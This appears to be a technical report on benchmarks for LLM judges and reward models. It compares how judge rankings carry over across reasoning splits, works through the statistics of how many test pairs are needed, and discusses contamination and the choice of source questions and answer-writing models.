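These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. In their FARE study, Xu and colleagues report that the later GPT-5 scored 79.57% on the whole benchmark, 6.5 points above o1. They give no scores by split, so it is unclear whether everyday questions are still the weak point.

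### Do the same judges lead on every split?

A split that is harder for every judge lowers all the scores but may not change their order, so the order of the judges is a better test of carry-over than the size of the gaps. The next table gives the rank correlation between each pair of splits, which is 1 if the judges rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlations are calculated from the published scores of 30 judges, leaving out two with systematic formatting problems.

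| | Multi-hop | Domain | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Multi-hop | | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Domain | | | 0.79 |

These correlations are fairly high, so much of the skill seems to carry over. The judges' ranking on mathematics also predicts their rankings on the other splits about as well as those rankings predict one another. If a developer could test only one kind of reasoning, mathematics would be as good a choice as any of the four.

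The correlations depend partly on a few judges that lead in every category. Without the six strongest judges, the correlation between scores on mathematics and everyday questions falls from 0.78 to 0.59. Developers often choose between judges of similar size and price, and for that choice the lower figure is more relevant.

In 81 of the 435 possible pairs of the 30 judges (19%), the judge with the higher mathematics score has the lower everyday score. Many of these reversals are small enough to be chance, but some are large. RISE-Judge-32B beats Qwen2.5-32B by 17 points on mathematics but trails it by 8 on everyday questions. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 by almost 10 points on mathematics but trails it on all three of the other splits.

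The order of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also reverses, with GPT-4o leading by 8.5 points on mathematics and trailing by 7.7 on everyday questions. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o is at a disadvantage when it judges pairs it wrote. But the disadvantage can't be the same for every kind of question, since GPT-4o leads by 11 points on multi-hop questions.

A judge chosen only for its mathematics score can do worse than other judges on other kinds of reasoning. Among fine-tuned judges with 14 billion parameters or fewer, RM-R1-14B has the best mathematics score, 68.08%, but it scores 25.33% on the domain questions, compared with 42.33% for J4R-7B.

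ReasoningJudgeBench has no coding pairs, but Xu and colleagues also tested 18 of the 30 judges on the coding pairs from PPE. Across these 18, the coding score has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the score on multi-hop questions, 0.66 with domain questions and 0.58 with everyday questions. The corresponding figures for mathematics are 0.87, 0.62 and 0.75. Coding scores therefore seem to predict everyday reasoning scores less well than mathematics scores do, although 18 judges are too few to be sure. The PPE answers also come from weaker models than GPT-4o, which may account for some of the difference.

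The FARE study tests judges on When2Call, a benchmark further removed from mathematics, in which the judge decides whether an assistant should use a software tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly or refuse. RM-R1-32B and CompassJudger-32B score almost the same on JudgeBench (54.29% and 54.57%) and on ReasoningJudgeBench (46.39% and 46.53%). On When2Call, CompassJudger-32B scores 51.89% and RM-R1-32B only 23.89%, about what random guessing would give. So two judges can score almost the same on a benchmark with four kinds of reasoning and still differ greatly on another judging task.

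The ranking of judges also changes between subjects when they assess one answer at a time. Bi and colleagues tested small models on competition mathematics and on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. In number theory, Gemma3-4B recognised 55.6% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B 23.8%, but in science Gemma3-4B recognised only 7% and Qwen3-8B 46%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of just 28 wrong science answers, of which Gemma3-4B would have caught two and Qwen3-8B 13. Even with so small a sample, the difference is too large to be explained by chance alone.

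### Training on some kinds of reasoning and testing on others

Comparing existing judge models doesn't show why they differ, because their developers trained them on different data. A more direct test is to train a judge on some kinds of reasoning and measure how much it improves on others. The J4R experiments allow this measurement, although Xu and colleagues designed them to test a training method.

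They trained on about 10,000 pairs made from the training questions of MATH (a set of competition problems) and ReClor (the set of short arguments from standardised tests). Three open models wrote the answers. They trained one judge, J4R-7B, from CompassJudger-7B and another from the general model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the change in consistent accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test pairs | Starting from CompassJudger-7B | Starting from Qwen2.5-7B |
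|---|---|---|
| ReasoningJudgeBench, mathematics | +10.8 | +25.8 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, multi-hop | +8.9 | +12.4 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, domain | +4.3 | +7.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, everyday | +4.3 | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | −1.8 | +17.9 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | +9.7 | +16.2 |
| JudgeBench, logic puzzles | +8.2 | +9.2 |
| JudgeBench, coding | +11.9 | +7.1 |
| PPE, mathematics | +7.1 | +11.8 |
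| PPE, code | +3.8 | −3.4 |

(For J4R-7B on the JudgeBench coding pairs, the paper prints 56.86%, which repeats the overall average. The other scores imply 21 correct pairs out of 42, or 50%, and the table uses that figure.)

On ReasoningJudgeBench, both judges improved most on mathematics and next most on the multi-hop split, which contains ReClor questions. They improved less on the two splits that had no counterpart in the training data, which is consistent with skill partly carrying over to other kinds of reasoning.

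The multi-hop result is hard to interpret because ReClor supplies 289 of the 598 pairs in that split. J4R-7B judged 53 more multi-hop pairs correctly than CompassJudger-7B. That entire gain could come from ReClor pairs, in which case the training did not improve judging of formal logic or school science. Separate scores for each source would show whether it did.

The pattern is different on JudgeBench, where training left J4R-7B with one fewer mathematics pair right and 15 more knowledge pairs, although the training included no general knowledge questions. CompassJudger-7B, the model it started from, already got 73% of those mathematics pairs right, so it may have had less room to improve. On PPE, the judge built on Qwen2.5-7B improved by almost 12 points on mathematics pairs but got worse on coding pairs. Getting better at judging mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee improvement even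 in judging code, the subject that benchmarks most often group with mathematics.

Most of J4R-7B's overall gain on ReasoningJudgeBench came from giving the same verdict in both answer orders, while its accuracy in a single order barely changed. Its gains on the domain and everyday splits may therefore show that consistency across answer orders carries over, rather than skill at checking reasoning. The judge built on Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence of skill, since its single-order accuracy rose by about 3.5 points.

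Training on reasoning can also harm other kinds of judging. J4R-7B scored 5.4 points lower than CompassJudger-7B on a test of helpfulness and safety and 2.3 points lower on long answers to open questions, but 2.7 points higher on summaries. The judge built on Qwen2.5-7B improved on all three after the same training. Xu and colleagues conclude that a weak starting model can easily improve at all kinds of judging, while a strong one loses some general ability when it specialises.

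Judging skill carries over only partly, even within mathematics. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs made from olympiad-style problems, then tested them on new answers to those problems and on answers to unseen problems. Of the 18 judges, which covered three base models, three training methods and two sets of answers, 17 did worse on the unseen problems. The average drop was about 5 points, and the largest was 10.2.

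A judge model that was trained on a problem may have memorized its answer, which would help it pick the correct response without checking the reasoning. Some of what a judge learns in training may therefore be solutions to particular problems, which are of little use on other problems, let alone other kinds of reasoning.

Training on a wider range of data is the obvious remedy, and FARE partly tests it. FARE-8B scores 51.05% on ReasoningJudgeBench, 10.5 points more than the model it started from. But its training data included questions from ReClor, StrategyQA and FOLIO, three datasets that also supply 431 of the benchmark's 1,483 pairs. The researchers removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the benchmarks, but practice on the same type of question could still explain some of the gain. Without separate scores for those 431 pairs, nobody can tell how much FARE-8B improved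 on the rest.

### General ability and differences between the splits

A single general ability might explain most of these results. If judges differed only in overall skill and the splits only in difficulty, scores would be lower on everyday questions than on mathematics, and the strongest judges would lead on every split. o1 comes close to this, ranking first on three of the four splits and only four pairs behind o3-mini on mathematics. However, a single ability does not easily explain the large reversals, such as the one between RISE-Judge-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, or the uneven gap between DeepSeek's two models.

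The splits differ in more than the kind of reasoning, and some of the other differences could also produce reversals. On the everyday split, only o1 and o4-mini scored above 50%, the most that guessing can yield on average. GPT-4o scored 32.31%, while a judge with no skill and GPT-4o's overall consistency of 73.5% would score about 37%. The paper does not give consistency by split, so GPT-4o and many other judges may be close to guessing on these pairs. The order of judges that are mostly guessing depends largely on luck and on their sensitivity to answer order, which would lower the correlation with mathematics regardless of the judges' skill.

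Lucky guesses are also more likely among the everyday answers than the mathematical ones, and some of the everyday labels are less certain. These defects alone could create a wide gap in scores. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs with sound answers and labels, in both mathematics and everyday reasoning. If a third of the everyday pairs gave it no basis for choosing, it would score between 25% and 50% on those, depending on how it guessed. Its everyday score would then be between 68% and 77%, even though it was equally skilled in both areas. o1's actual gap is wider, at 32 points, but harder questions could account for the rest.

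Some low scores may have nothing to do with reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B scores 10% on the domain questions, while the older Llama-3.1-70B scores 30.67%. A problem with the newer model's output is a more likely explanation than a loss of knowledge. Output problems may also explain why the larger RM-R1 judges do badly on these questions, since Xu and colleagues report systematic formatting problems in the smallest RM-R1 judge.

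### A comparison that could separate the causes

A fairer comparison would begin by making the splits more alike. For each kind of reasoning, testers could choose questions that the generator answered correctly in a similar share of its 20 attempts, give every question the same number of answer options, and have people check the labels. If the gap between mathematics and everyday reasoning then disappeared, the differences in questions and labels would have caused it.

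With a second source dataset for each kind of reasoning, testers could also check whether two causal datasets produce more similar rankings of the judges than a causal and a mathematics dataset do. If so, judging causal reasoning is partly a separate skill, and a benchmark needs to test it separately. If the rankings are about equally similar for every pair of datasets, a general ability is enough to explain them, and adding kinds of reasoning would do little to improve the choice of judge.

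A further test is to give the judges the correct answer. If their scores on the everyday pairs then rose to match their mathematics scores, the main problem would have been that they couldn't solve the questions. If the scores stayed low, the more likely causes would be labels that conflict with the reasoning or trouble reading the answers.

The training experiment needs a similar extension. Researchers could train four copies of one judge, one each on mathematics, code, causal reasoning and commonsense, using the same number of pairs for each. They could then test every copy on all four kinds of reasoning, using sources it had not seen. Reporting both single-order accuracy and consistent accuracy would show whether a copy had learned to recognise better reasoning or only to ignore the order of the answers.

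## How many pairs a judge benchmark needs

A judge's score depends partly on which pairs the benchmark happens to contain. A judge that is right on half of all pairs of some kind might get 185 right in one set of 350 and 168 in another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score on the sample then estimates the score on the whole pool, and a formula gives the estimate's likely error.

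If the judge is right on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of draws, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. That distance is the 95% margin. The formula suits consistent accuracy, which counts each pair as simply right or wrong. The margin is widest at 50%, and these are its values there:

| Set of pairs | Number | 95% margin, in points either way |
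|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, all | 350 | 5.2 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 154 | 7.9 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | 15.1 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, all | 1,483 | 2.5 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, multi-hop | 598 | 4.0 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, mathematics | 260 | 6.1 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, causal | 89 | 10.4 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, StrategyQA | 54 | 13.3 |

A judge that scores 50% on JudgeBench's coding pairs could therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

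Because the margin depends on the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many pairs. ReasoningJudgeBench has 4.2 times as many pairs as JudgeBench, and its margin is about half as wide. Halving the margin again would take about 5,900 pairs.

The margin of error for single-order accuracy is harder to calculate, because the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. For example, a judge might be right in both orders on 45% of 350 pairs, wrong in both on 28% and inconsistent on 27%. Treating its 700 verdicts as independent gives a margin of 3.6 points. The correct method scores each pair 1, ½ or 0 and uses the variation among the 350 scores, which gives a margin of 4.4 points.

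### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Developers usually want to know which of two judges is better, and a separate margin of error for each judge is a poor guide to that. When both judges are tested on the same pairs, the gap between their scores comes only from the pairs that exactly one of them gets right.

Suppose that judge A alone is right on b pairs and judge B alone on c pairs. The gap between their scores is (b − c)/n. If d is the share of pairs on which exactly one is right and g is the gap, the standard error of the gap is

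SE = √((d − g²)/n)

If d is 30% and the gap between two judges is 5 points, the margin on the gap is 5.7 points with JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 2.8 points with ReasoningJudgeBench's 1,483. The gap would therefore be within the range of chance on JudgeBench and clearly outside it on ReasoningJudgeBench. If the judges were tested on separate sets of 350 pairs, the margin would be about 7.4 points, so testing both on the same pairs narrows the margin as much as adding two-thirds more pairs would.

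McNemar's test uses the same counts to compute (b − c)²/(b + c) and compares the result with 3.84, a threshold it would exceed by chance 5% of the time if the judges were equally good. A split of 61 to 44 on 350 pairs gives 2.75, below the threshold, while a split of 260 to 185 on 1,483 pairs gives 12.6, well above it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) applied this test to 400 pairs and estimated that a significant result would take about 40 to 50 pairs on which exactly one method was right. Significance also depends on how those pairs split between the two methods. If there were 45, a split of 30 to 15 would be significant, but 23 to 22 would not. The paper advises reading a non-significant result as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size, rather than as evidence that there is no effect.

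The share d depends heavily on which two judges are compared. Two judges that score 93% and 95% err on 7% and 5% of the pairs, so d is at most 12%. But Nandakishore found that CLM, a judge that performs close to chance, agreed with a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B, on only 48.2% of JudgeBench items. When neither judge can call a tie, exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so d was 51.8%. A tester therefore needs both judges' verdicts on each pair to calculate d, because their overall scores do not determine it.

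### Choosing the number of pairs in advance

A benchmark that is just large enough for a 5-point gap to equal its margin will miss a true 5-point gap about half the time. To plan for a more reliable result, Miller and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, both use a formula with a second requirement, that the test should detect a true gap of a given size 80% of the time. In the notation above, it is

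n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

The constant combines the 5% risk of a false alarm with the 20% risk of missing a true gap. The formula gives these approximate numbers of pairs:

| True gap | Exactly one judge right on 15% of pairs | Exactly one judge right on 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,610 |
| 2 points | 2,940 | 5,880 |

At d = 30%, JudgeBench can reliably detect gaps of about 8 points and ReasoningJudgeBench gaps of about 4. JudgeBench would detect a 5-point gap only about 40% of the time. To compare judges on one kind of reasoning, developers need enough pairs in that split alone. All four splits of ReasoningJudgeBench are large enough to detect a 10-point gap, but the 89 causal pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points, and the 54 StrategyQA pairs only gaps of about 20.

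Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example assumes that each score is a probability free of random variation, which makes the scores less variable than right-or-wrong verdicts. With right-or-wrong verdicts and d = 30%, detecting the same gap takes about 2,600 pairs. At that d, ReasoningJudgeBench meets Miller's recommendation but has too few pairs to detect a 3-point gap reliably.

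Even a very large benchmark can fail to separate models ranked next to each other. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, the exam collection that supplied JudgeBench's knowledge questions. The models were answering questions, not judging answers. With all 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were still too small to detect with 80% reliability.

A gap can also pass the usual 5% test without meeting this standard. Two models differed by 0.46 points on another benchmark, HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 4.9% under one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% under another. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

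Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with standard calculators. Many assume that two models answer separate sets of questions, so users may try to adjust the result for shared questions. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results, the correct number is 1,028 questions. Three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala compared gave 515 after the usual adjustment, which counts the variation of only one model.

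Comparing many judges at once also produces false positives. The 32 judges that Xu and colleagues tested form 496 comparisons, and about 25 of these would pass a 5% test even if all the judges were equally good. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges of step-by-step reasoning, uses the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Correcting for all 496 raises the margin of error on the gap between two judges on ReasoningJudgeBench from 2.8 to about 5.5 points. The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, and a developer choosing between two judges named in advance doesn't need it.

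### JudgeBench's enlargement test

Tan and colleagues defend the size of JudgeBench in two ways. One is that its 350 pairs are similar in number to other judge benchmarks, such as LLMBar with 419 items and FairEval with 80. The comparison is accurate but weak support, because FairEval's margin of error at 50% accuracy is 11 points.

For their second argument, they enlarged the knowledge part from 154 to 770 pairs, tested six judges on both versions and found that the ranking did not change. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the score on the 616 added pairs, assuming that the enlarged set contains the original one.

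| Judge | Original 154 pairs | Enlarged set of 770 | Added 616 pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.34% | 63.25% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.30% | 52.60% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.65% | 46.49% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.05% | 44.03% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.31% | 40.00% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.06% | 39.35% | 40.4% |

The added pairs alone rank the six judges in the same order as the small set, except for a tie at the bottom. Six judges can be ordered in 720 ways, so this agreement shows that the small set's ranking is not mostly noise. For judges whose scores range from 35% to 62%, 154 pairs are enough to recover the broad order.

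It does not show that the small set can separate judges of similar skill. In the original set, Llama-3.1-70B got 79 pairs correct and GPT-4o got 78. In the enlarged set, they were 47 pairs apart, or 6.1 points. A developer who saw only the original scores could reasonably have called the two judges equal, although one was probably clearly better on this kind of question. If a single pair had gone the other way, they would have tied, and the enlargement would have changed the ranking.

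The order at the bottom is even less certain. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku each got 249 of the added pairs right, so Llama's lead in the enlarged set comes entirely from the original pairs. If exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the 770 pairs, the margin of error on the gap between them is almost 4 points, and the observed gap is only 0.65. GPT-4o's 2.5-point lead over GPT-4o-mini is also within that margin.

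An unchanged ranking is a coarse measure because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. GPT-4o's score fell by 4.2 points and Claude 3 Haiku's rose by 4.3, both within the small set's margin of about 8 points. The experiment also covered only the largest part of JudgeBench. The case that 42 coding pairs are enough is much weaker, since each pair changes the score by 2.4 points.

### Pairs that are not independent

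The formulas above assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs made from the same question provide less information than pairs made from different questions, because a judge that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how strongly results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

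The correction could be large for some benchmarks of judges and reward models. The correctness part of PPE has 12,775 pairs, five from each of 2,555 sets of answers. Its margin of error at 50% accuracy is 0.9 points if all pairs are independent and 1.9 points if pairs from the same set always give the same result. RewardBench's 984 code items come from 164 problems, so the corresponding margins are 3.1 and 7.7 points. For each benchmark, the true margin lies between these two limits.

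ReasoningJudgeBench mostly avoids reusing questions because Xu and colleagues kept one pair per question from each generator. JudgeBench's enlarged knowledge set may reuse them more. The original 1,400 questions gave only 347 mixed-outcome questions, so reaching 770 pairs required either more questions or several pairs from some of them. Tan and colleagues do not say which they used. If they reused questions, the enlarged set is less informative than its size suggests.

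Questions on the same subject can be related too. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, six of the nine gaps between neighbours were undetectable, up from four.

### Error bars for small splits

The simple formula for the margin relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

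One JudgeBench result shows the worst case. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. With p = 1, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 42 pairs had proved that the judge never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 42 correct out of 42, this gives a range of 91.6% to 100%. Their other recommendation, a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, gives almost the same range, 91.8% to 99.9%.

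The choice between the Wilson interval and the simple formula matters less for a whole benchmark. For 175 correct out of 350, the Wilson margin is 5.21 points and the simple margin is 5.24. Following Miller's advice to use the simple formula therefore makes little difference for overall scores in the middle of the range, but small splits and scores near 0% or 100% need the Wilson interval.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that common statistical methods can misstate the uncertainty, sometimes wildly, on tests with fewer than 100 items. He prefers to compare two systems item by item and report an interval for the difference, because noise that affects both systems then cancels out. His software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. Arawjo, like Bowyer and colleagues, also warns against using the bootstrap on small samples.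 This popular method repeatedly draws new sets from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies.

The bootstrap is less of a concern in larger tests, such as Nandakishore's preregistered study of CLM. CLM's JudgeBench score of 0.475 has a 95% interval from 0.426 to 0.518, based on 10,000 bootstrap draws that kept items with the same prompt together. The interval's width is consistent with a sample of about 430 pairs, which would be the 70% of JudgeBench's 620 pairs that the study set aside for testing. For a sample that size, the simple formula gives a margin of 4.7 points, close to the bootstrap interval's half-width of 4.6 points.

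The interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Its upper end is more useful to a developer because it means a true accuracy much above 52% is unlikely. A score of 47.5% on the 42 coding pairs alone would not have ruled out a true accuracy above 60% for CLM.

Such reporting is still uncommon. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

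### Running the judge more than once

A judge whose verdict on the same pair can vary between runs adds a second source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the judge several times on each pair and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because most of the error left after ten runs comes from the choice of questions.

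Tan and colleagues instead set most judges to always write the most likely output, which makes the results repeatable. Miller advises against changing this setting just to reduce noise. A judge that would pick the correct answer on a given pair 60% of the time then picks it every time, and one that would pick it 40% of the time never does. This turns variation between runs into variation between pairs, which more runs can't reduce. The setting is reasonable if developers will use the judge the same way.

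### How split sizes affect the average

The multi-hop split makes up 40% of the ReasoningJudgeBench score partly because of how many usable pairs its source datasets yielded, so this weight doesn't measure how important multi-hop reasoning is.

The ranking of two similar judges can depend on the weights. GPT-4o scores 45.25% on ReasoningJudgeBench and J4R-7B scores 45.04%, a difference of three pairs. If the four splits count equally, J4R-7B leads 46.05% to 44.30%, because GPT-4o's main advantage is on the large multi-hop split. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-405B leads GPT-4o by one pair, but GPT-4o leads by 2.4 points if the four parts count equally. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance, so neither weighting shows which judge is better.

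A developer can also choose weights to match the intended use, such as 70% for everyday reasoning if the judge will mostly evaluate everyday advice. If each split has its own weight w, score p and number of pairs n, the standard error of the weighted average is √(Σ w²p(1 − p)/n). Equal weights widen the margin of error from 2.5 to 2.7 points on ReasoningJudgeBench. On JudgeBench, they widen it from 5.2 to 5.9 points because the 42 coding pairs then count for a quarter of the score.

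### What more pairs cannot fix

The margin measures only the error from drawing a limited number of pairs, so adding pairs doesn't correct for wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are reversed, a perfect judge will score about 95% instead of 100%, however many pairs the benchmark has. The margin around that score is 2.3 points with 350 pairs and 0.2 points with 35,000.

Arawjo describes a similar danger when researchers run statistical tests on a judge's verdicts. If the judge favors one side, collecting more verdicts makes a false difference look more certain. His remedy is to have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the result. Benchmark builders could likewise check the labels of a random sample of pairs. Checking 200 labels would measure an error rate of 5% to within about 3 percentage points, and might improve a benchmark more than adding 200 unchecked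 pairs.

Adding more pairs from the same source also leaves gaps in coverage. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). ReasoningJudgeBench's causal pairs all come from one BIG-Bench Extra Hard task, so the similar questions are others from that task. Ten thousand more of them would make the score on that task very precise but wouldn't show how the judge would do on other types of causal questions. A margin of error for causal reasoning in general would have to include the variation between source datasets, which can't be estimated from a single source.

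## Choosing the source questions and the models that answer them

Covering more kinds of reasoning requires more source datasets. For each dataset, the benchmark's builder has to decide whether it matters that the questions have been public for years, and which models should write the answers.

### Old questions and new ones

New questions are preferable mainly because they reduce the risk of contamination, where a model's training data included material from the test. Tan and colleagues took 196 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs from two sources meant to avoid this, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. LiveBench releases new questions every month, and they describe LiveCodeBench, which supplied the coding pairs, as free of contamination. The rest come from MMLU-Pro, a fixed collection.

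ReasoningJudgeBench mixes old and new sources. Four datasets from 2018 to 2022 (ARC-Challenge, ReClor, StrategyQA and FOLIO) supply 491 of its pairs, a third of the total, and the rest come from 2024 and 2025 datasets. Xu and colleagues say they chose this mix for its difficulty, rather than to address contamination. They wanted recent, challenging questions as well as older ones that models still get wrong after years in public, which they call "fundamentally challenging".

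The mixed-outcome rule gives this argument some support. If GPT-4o had memorised the answer to an old question, it would probably have answered correctly all 20 times, and the rule would have excluded the question. But the rule doesn't screen for answers that other judges may have memorised and GPT-4o had not, and newer judges have had more chances to memorise them.

Regularly updated sources protect a benchmark only for a while, because its pairs stay the same after publication. JudgeBench's pairs date from 2024, so a judge released in 2026 could have been trained on both the questions and the labels. A builder can make new pairs from newer questions by the same procedure, but testers then have to rerun older judges before comparing scores.

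Malik and colleagues went further with RewardBench 2, taking about 70% of its questions from unpublished prompts that people had typed into a chatbot and checking for overlap with 20 widely used tests. They wanted to know whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how much the reward model helps a language model on such tests. If the benchmark and the tests shared questions, a reward model that had memorised the answers would look good on both, and the correlation would exaggerate the benchmark's value.

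Questions from users come without an answer key. For the mathematics part, Malik and colleagues used majority voting among model answers to find candidates, then checked every item by hand, which left 183 questions. Existing datasets take much less work for a builder who needs over a thousand pairs with outcome labels.

### Signs that judges have seen the test

If a judge's training data included the pairs themselves, the judge may have memorised their labels, even the wrong ones, as well as the answers to the questions.

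Tan and colleagues suspect contamination in the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the best model scored 97%. Its mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with a human label on each step, which developers commonly use to train reward models.

PRM800K can't be the whole explanation, because it contains only mathematics. Code counts for half of the reasoning score, so a model that scores 97% overall must be right on at least 94% of the code pairs. Many of the items are also easy. When Land and Bikel ran 108 text-writing models on the benchmark to audit its labels, they set aside 226 of 1,346 reasoning items, mostly because every model gave the same answer. They set aside only 8 of 249 JudgeBench pairs. Contamination could also make models agree, but the panel included very small models, so easy items are the simpler explanation. Differences in style between human and model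 solutions are another possible cause.

A judge that evaluates answers well should usually reject a wrong label, so frequent agreement with wrong labels suggests it has learned something about the benchmark. Land and Bikel checked six reward models against the labels their audit had flagged as probably wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2 (the version built on Llama-3.1-8B) agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. The same model leads the RewardBench 2 ranking with 84.1%.

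Land and Bikel consider two explanations. The developer trained the model on 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, which may have included benchmark items by accident. Alternatively, the developer may have generated training data, or chosen between versions of the model, in ways that favored these benchmarks. The developer has not released the training data for this version, so outsiders can't check.

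They also note that a model may use the same labelling rule as a benchmark without having seen its items. This is plausible because 596 of the 842 labels that the audit flagged in benchmarks for judges and reward models are in RM-Bench. Many of those 596 favor a short answer over a detailed one, and a reward model that had learned to discount detail would agree with them. Only 21 of the 842 are in JudgeBench, so the finding is weak evidence that this model, let alone judges in general, had seen JudgeBench.

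### How many pairs a source yields

The number of pairs a source supplies depends on how many of its questions the generator answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The table shows how many pairs GPT-4o's answers yielded, assuming Xu and colleagues used every question in their sources. GPT-4o had 20 attempts per question for ReasoningJudgeBench and five for the MMLU-Pro questions in JudgeBench.

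| Source | Questions | Usable pairs | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Boolean Expressions | 200 | 161 | 81% |
| BBEH Hyperbaton | 200 | 114 | 57% |
| BBEH Disambiguation QA | 120 | 68 | 57% |
| BBEH Causal Understanding | 200 | 89 | 45% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro sample | 1,400 | 347 | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | over 300 | 42 | under 14% |

Yield depends on how easy the answers are to guess as well as on how hard the questions are. It was highest for Boolean Expressions, where GPT-4o was close to guessing. Over 20 attempts, random guessing among the five options would produce both correct and incorrect answers to 99% of the questions. A three-digit AIME answer is much harder to guess, so most problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve dropped out.

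Adding GPT-4.1-mini's answers brought the number of AIME pairs to 38. Boolean Expressions still has more than four times as many pairs and makes up 11% of the benchmark. A generator that evaluated such expressions reliably would not have produced most of those pairs.

When one model answers all the source questions, the mix that ends up in the benchmark partly reflects that model's weaknesses. In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet yielded 26% fewer coding pairs than GPT-4o from the same sources, 33% fewer mixed-outcome knowledge questions, 39% fewer mathematics pairs and 48% fewer reasoning pairs. A benchmark that kept every pair from Claude would therefore have had a smaller share of reasoning questions than one that kept every pair from GPT-4o.

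Builders can correct for this by limiting how many pairs they take from each source. Tan and colleagues did so for the knowledge questions, taking 11 pairs per discipline. Frick and colleagues did so throughout PPE, where each of the five sources supplies about 510 sets of answers. But this leaves out some usable pairs, and if all parts are to be equal, the smallest source limits the size of the benchmark.

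### One strong generator or several weaker ones

Almost all the answers in JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench come from GPT-4o. For PPE, Frick and colleagues used four weaker models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered up to 500 random questions from each source, and the researchers drew 128 sets of answers per model and source where enough were available. They used several models because they expected some models' answers to be harder to judge than others'.

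Both answers in a PPE pair still come from the same model, so the pairs keep the main advantage of the JudgeBench procedure. The procedure's main disadvantage is that pairs are hardest for the model that wrote them, as the Claude-written pairs showed. PPE spreads this disadvantage across four models, each of which wrote only about a quarter of the answers.

Weaker generators may make mistakes that are easier to spot, or that leave clues. Frick and colleagues' results include a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably always prefers the longer answer. It scored between 48% and 52% on four sources but only 31% on the code pairs. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore have been right on about 69% of the code pairs, and only one of the 15 judges and reward models in their table did better. Matching the lengths of the two answers, as Xu and colleagues did, would remove most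 of this clue.

PPE and JudgeBench both use MMLU-Pro questions, so their results allow a rough comparison of the models that wrote the answers. The four reward models tested on both benchmarks averaged 63% on answers from PPE's four models and 59% on JudgeBench's answers from GPT-4o, so the weaker models' pairs may be slightly easier to judge. InternLM2-7B scored 67% on PPE and 56% on JudgeBench, while Skywork's 27B model scored 54% on PPE and 60% on JudgeBench. The margin of error on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs is about 8 points, so much of this difference could be due to chance.

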